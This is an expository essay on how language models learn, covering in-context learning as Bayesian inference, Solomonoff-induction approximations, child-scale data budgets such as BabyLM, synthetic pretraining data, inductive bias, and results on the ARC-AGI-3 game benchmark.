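Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse the size of such errors for numerical prediction. Each prompt in their setting comes from a random type of task, such as linear functions, and a random function of that type. The prompt contains noisy examples of the function, and the model has to predict its value at a new input. The expected squared error is then the sum of two parts:

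error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the Bayesian prediction, and better pretraining can reduce it. The posterior variance is the error that even the Bayesian prediction makes, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

For a simplified transformer of the best size, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap is at most proportional to

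(pN)^(−2α/(d + 2α)) + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the number of pretraining prompts, p is the number of examples in each, and d is the number of values in one example. The exponent α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes when the examples change. With d = 8 and α = 1, the first term falls as the fifth root of pN, so halving it takes 32 times as many pretraining examples. Identifying the type of task from the prompt is much easier. The error from not knowing the type falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each new example favours the true type on average.

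These results rest on strong assumptions. The simplified transformer pays equal attention to every example, which suffices here because the examples are independent and their order doesn't matter, unlike the order of sentences in a book. The bound also assumes that training finds the best weights and that new tasks come from the same mixture as the training tasks. If the inputs come from a different distribution, the gap can grow in proportion to the difference between the distributions.

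Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a standard GPT-2 network, an early language-model design, on a mixture of linear and nonlinear functions. Its error closely followed the Bayesian predictor's and, after a few examples, approached that of a predictor that already knew the type of task. A formula containing both N and p explained 91 percent of the variation in the Bayes gap, while formulas with only one explained at most 3 percent. These results are good evidence for Bayesian behaviour, but the prior is the mixture of tasks in the training data, which may be far from universal.

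Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the larger claim that language models approximate the universal prior M itself. They use a language model to compress a text x by arithmetic coding. A program containing the model, the compressed text and a random seed can print x and continue it. Adding up 2^(−length) over the programs for all seeds gives M̄(x), which can't exceed M(x) because M(x) also includes every other program for x. A lower training loss shortens the compressed text, so M̄(x) rises towards M(x).

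The inequality alone doesn't show that M̄ is close to M, so Wan and Mei have to assume this when they turn to prediction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that shortening one family of programs doesn't make the contribution of all other programs negligible. The same construction would work even for a model that assigns every token the same probability, although M̄ would then be much smaller.

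Wan and Mei also leave the weights out of the program length by building them into the reference machine. For a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each, this moves 112 billion bits into a constant, so the machine is far from a neutral starting point. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a more natural approach, in which the store of background data q can contain the training data or the weights of a pretrained model. Their regret theorem then describes what an unlimited predictor could do with that knowledge, though the actual model may do much worse.

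### How much text a child and a model receive

A language model can learn from just a few examples in a prompt, but only after pretraining on far more words than a person ever hears. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Its two standard tracks allow fewer than 100 million and fewer than 10 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The larger limit matches the number of words a child is estimated to have heard by about age 13.

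Commercial models are trained on far more text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an additional training run for Indian languages with a budget of 100 billion tokens, about a thousand times the larger BabyLM limit. This run only adapted an already pretrained model. Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the limit. A child hearing words at the usual rate would need about 3.5 million years to hear that many.

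This ratio exaggerates how much text it takes to learn a language. Large models also learn programming, law, medicine and dozens of other languages, which no child does. Children can also see what people are talking about and ask questions. They inherit a brain that evolution has shaped, and the word count doesn't include any knowledge or bias that came with it.

BabyLM makes the comparison fairer by limiting the text and testing mainly grammar. But it doesn't limit computation, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that models may read their text up to ten times. The 2025 winner on the language tests of the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. The choice of hidden words also changed during training. Other strong entries combined this task with next-word prediction.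 These improvements came from changing the training task, without building in any rules of grammar.

Stern and colleagues trained models on only 100 million tokens of web text, repeated several times, and tested them on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. The models picked the grammatical sentence in 72 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So a general network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as much language as a child encounters, but it still makes many mistakes.

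*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes a scientific aim of the challenge as well as the practical one of using less data. The results of experiments on a model are more likely to apply to people if the model learned under conditions similar to theirs.

### Writing a prior as artificial data

If a learner mainly lacks general habits of prediction, a designer can try to teach it those habits with artificial data, which require only computation to generate. This combines the two routes, because the designer chooses a prior and then trains the learner on samples from it.

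The samples can encode knowledge that no ordinary record can, such as the mixed prior about black ravens. A designer could invent thousands of bird species, give half of them a single colour shared by every member, and train a model on sightings of each species. To minimise its loss, the model would have to predict the colours of a new species according to the mixed prior.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with a prior close to the universal one. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output, using 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. In theory, a network with unlimited capacity and perfect training would converge to Solomonoff induction as the limits on the programs were lifted. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal form of this training that uses a prior over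 universal priors and is just as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

Larger networks predicted the programs' output better, and all of them had a lower loss than a rough bound calculated from the programs' lengths. Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate at algorithmic tasks such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that most random programs do nothing of interest to people, but they prove that a designer can make useful programs more common without losing universality, as long as every program keeps a nonzero probability.

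McCoy and Griffiths used a narrower prior in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). This prior generates formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB repeated any number of times. It generates languages with shorter rules more often. In each round of training, a copy of an LSTM learned one language from a few strings, and the researchers adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

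In tests on 56 new languages, an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for the task, while the specially prepared LSTM needed nearly as few as the program. The prepared LSTM was also faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both kinds of LSTM on English that parents spoke to their children. They report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss per word. The last column of the table gives the difference in bits.

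| Words of English | Units in each layer | Perplexity, ordinary start | Perplexity, prepared start | Bits saved per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.006 |
| 4.25 million | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 0.04 |
| 266,000 | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 0.16 |

The benefit nearly disappeared in the largest experiment, as expected of a prior when there is plenty of evidence. But the pattern was less regular across all combinations of network size and data, and some large networks with little data gained nothing. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs a fair amount of English before it can adapt what it learned from languages with at most ten symbols. The prepared networks did better at what their training had emphasised, such as long chains of phrases like "the book on the chair in the room".

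*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that good starting weights are not a prior. A prior penalises complicated hypotheses throughout learning, but nothing keeps a network near its starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained their networks on each small set of strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more passes, the networks began to memorise the examples, and their loss on new strings rose.

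They also tested the network on the language in which a number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, it scored perfectly on the original test, which considers only the 25 most common strings. But it could tell where a string should end only if the string had at most 38 As, and 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and was right at any length. An LSTM can represent the necessary counter, so the network failed because of the solution that training found. The method does make learning faster, but the knowledge it transfers is much weaker than the original prior.

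### Artificial data before real text

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tests a simpler method, training on a formal language first and then on ordinary text. The most effective language used 128 types of brackets, and every opened bracket had to close eventually. According to Stern and colleagues, training on this language first reduced the loss of a model with a billion weights by about 0.6 percent after 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Lee and colleagues (2026) instead used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow the same random rule, and lowered the perplexity of a somewhat larger model by 5.7 percent.

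Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automaton experiments with a model of 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of text, and found a similar gain of 5.4 percent. They then initialized the model's token representations with smaller random numbers. This improved the model trained without artificial data by 9 percent, and the artificial data no longer made any difference. Part of the automata's apparent benefit had therefore come from compensating for poor initial values.

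For a model with 336 million weights, pretraining on either brackets or automata reduced the loss after 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, even with the best starting weights. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. Artificial data therefore seem to help most when the amount of text is about as much language as a child experiences.

Artificial data are still a poor use of computation. In other experiments, Stern and colleagues fixed the total computation and spent up to 10 percent of it on artificial data. Even when the models had only 100 million tokens of text, training on the text again lowered the loss more than any of the artificial data did. The result was the same for a model with 881 million weights and a budget of 50 billion tokens. Mixing in the artificial data throughout training prevented the model from forgetting them but didn't significantly improve its predictions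 of text. They tested only a few kinds of artificial data, so a better kind might be worthwhile.

### Training without any real data

The brackets and automata came from fixed generators. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead use a second network as the generator. It writes short programs, a computer runs them, and the learner predicts the output. Both networks start with random weights, and neither trains on real data.

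To reward the generator for writing useful programs, Cowsik and colleagues calculate how each output would change the learner's weights, and reward the generator if this change lines up with the learner's recent progress. Output that the learner has mastered would hardly change the weights, and noise would change them in directions unrelated to that progress, so both receive little reward. Rewarding difficult output would fail because the generator could add random bytes that nobody can predict.

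After 512 rounds, the generator had written programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for sequences based on squares and cubes. Random generation would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce any of these. The learner's loss on real text, images, music and speech fell as a power law in the amount of computation, although it had never trained on any of them. Learners trained on random programs improved much more slowly. Learners trained on artificial grammars did better on text and code but worse on images and sound, so a specialised prior was better in its own area.

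The learner could also learn new tasks from a prompt. Given examples of sums, it first copied numbers it had seen, and then its predictions became less confident. After about four examples it could add the last four binary digits, and after eight it could add the rest.

Human choices and real data did have some influence, because the researchers tried several rewards before settling on this one and chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring the loss on real text and DNA. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so nobody knows whether the method works at the scale of commercial models.

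Cowsik and colleagues separate general patterns, such as copying and nesting, from what they call contingent information, which depends on the particular world. Their method can produce only general patterns, so a model cannot learn the capital of France or the error rate of a smoke detector from any amount of its output. A designer who knows such facts still has to supply them through real data, the prompt or the prior.

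### The bias that training data can't supply

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a model's artificial data alone can't explain its abilities. In their view, data from the universal prior can't supply an inductive bias any more than other data can, so something else must make the network choose a function that works on new inputs.

Training on many earlier problems doesn't avoid this, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem and needs its own inductive bias. Suppose each problem is a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with values in the same range, and a learner has seen the complete answers to 1,000 of them. Those answers are logically consistent with all 19^19 possible functions for problem 1,001. If the learner begins by treating all sequences of problems as equally likely, it will be no better at problem 1,001 than it was at the first.

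In the experiments with artificial data, too, the design of the network affected what it learned from the same data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same sequences, and only the LSTMs coped with sequences four times as long. McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well for transformers, probably because LSTMs are better at some of the operations in the formal languages.

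Despite this objection, designers may not have to build in much. Evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that networks share a broad preference for simple functions. Ebtekar and colleagues propose studying how close this preference is to a universal one before training. If it is close, data can replace most hand-built structure, and the remaining bias can be the same for every task.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

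People can learn a new video game within minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this speed comes from earlier knowledge. They took a simple game with ladders, enemies and a key, and kept its rules but changed its pictures so that players could no longer rely on familiar cues. In some versions, an object's appearance no longer showed what it was. In others, objects were hard to tell from the background, or things that behaved alike no longer looked alike.

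Players needed about two minutes for the original game and more than 20 minutes for the hardest version. General expectations were especially important, such as that objects matter and that similar-looking things behave similarly. The comparison between a person and AIXI with an empty history is therefore as uneven for video games as it is for chess. The study can't show how much of this knowledge comes from experience and how much from evolution, and even in the hardest version, players could still use everything else they knew about games.

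*ARC-AGI-3*, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, applies a similar idea to AI. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the player acts compared with people. At its release, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored below 1 percent.

Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard test setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same setup. It scored 100 percent, verified by ARC Prize, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Only the standard scores are comparable between the two models. Astra's two scores differ by about 30 points, which shows how much a result can depend on how the test connects a model to the game.

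Models that learned mostly from data can therefore now learn unfamiliar games quickly. The scores don't show how much of this ability comes from pretraining on text and how much from later training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. They also don't show whether the models rely on the same expectations as people. One way to test for shared expectations would be to give the models the altered games of Dubey and colleagues. If models slow down where people do, they have probably acquired similar knowledge about objects, though from far more text than any person could read.
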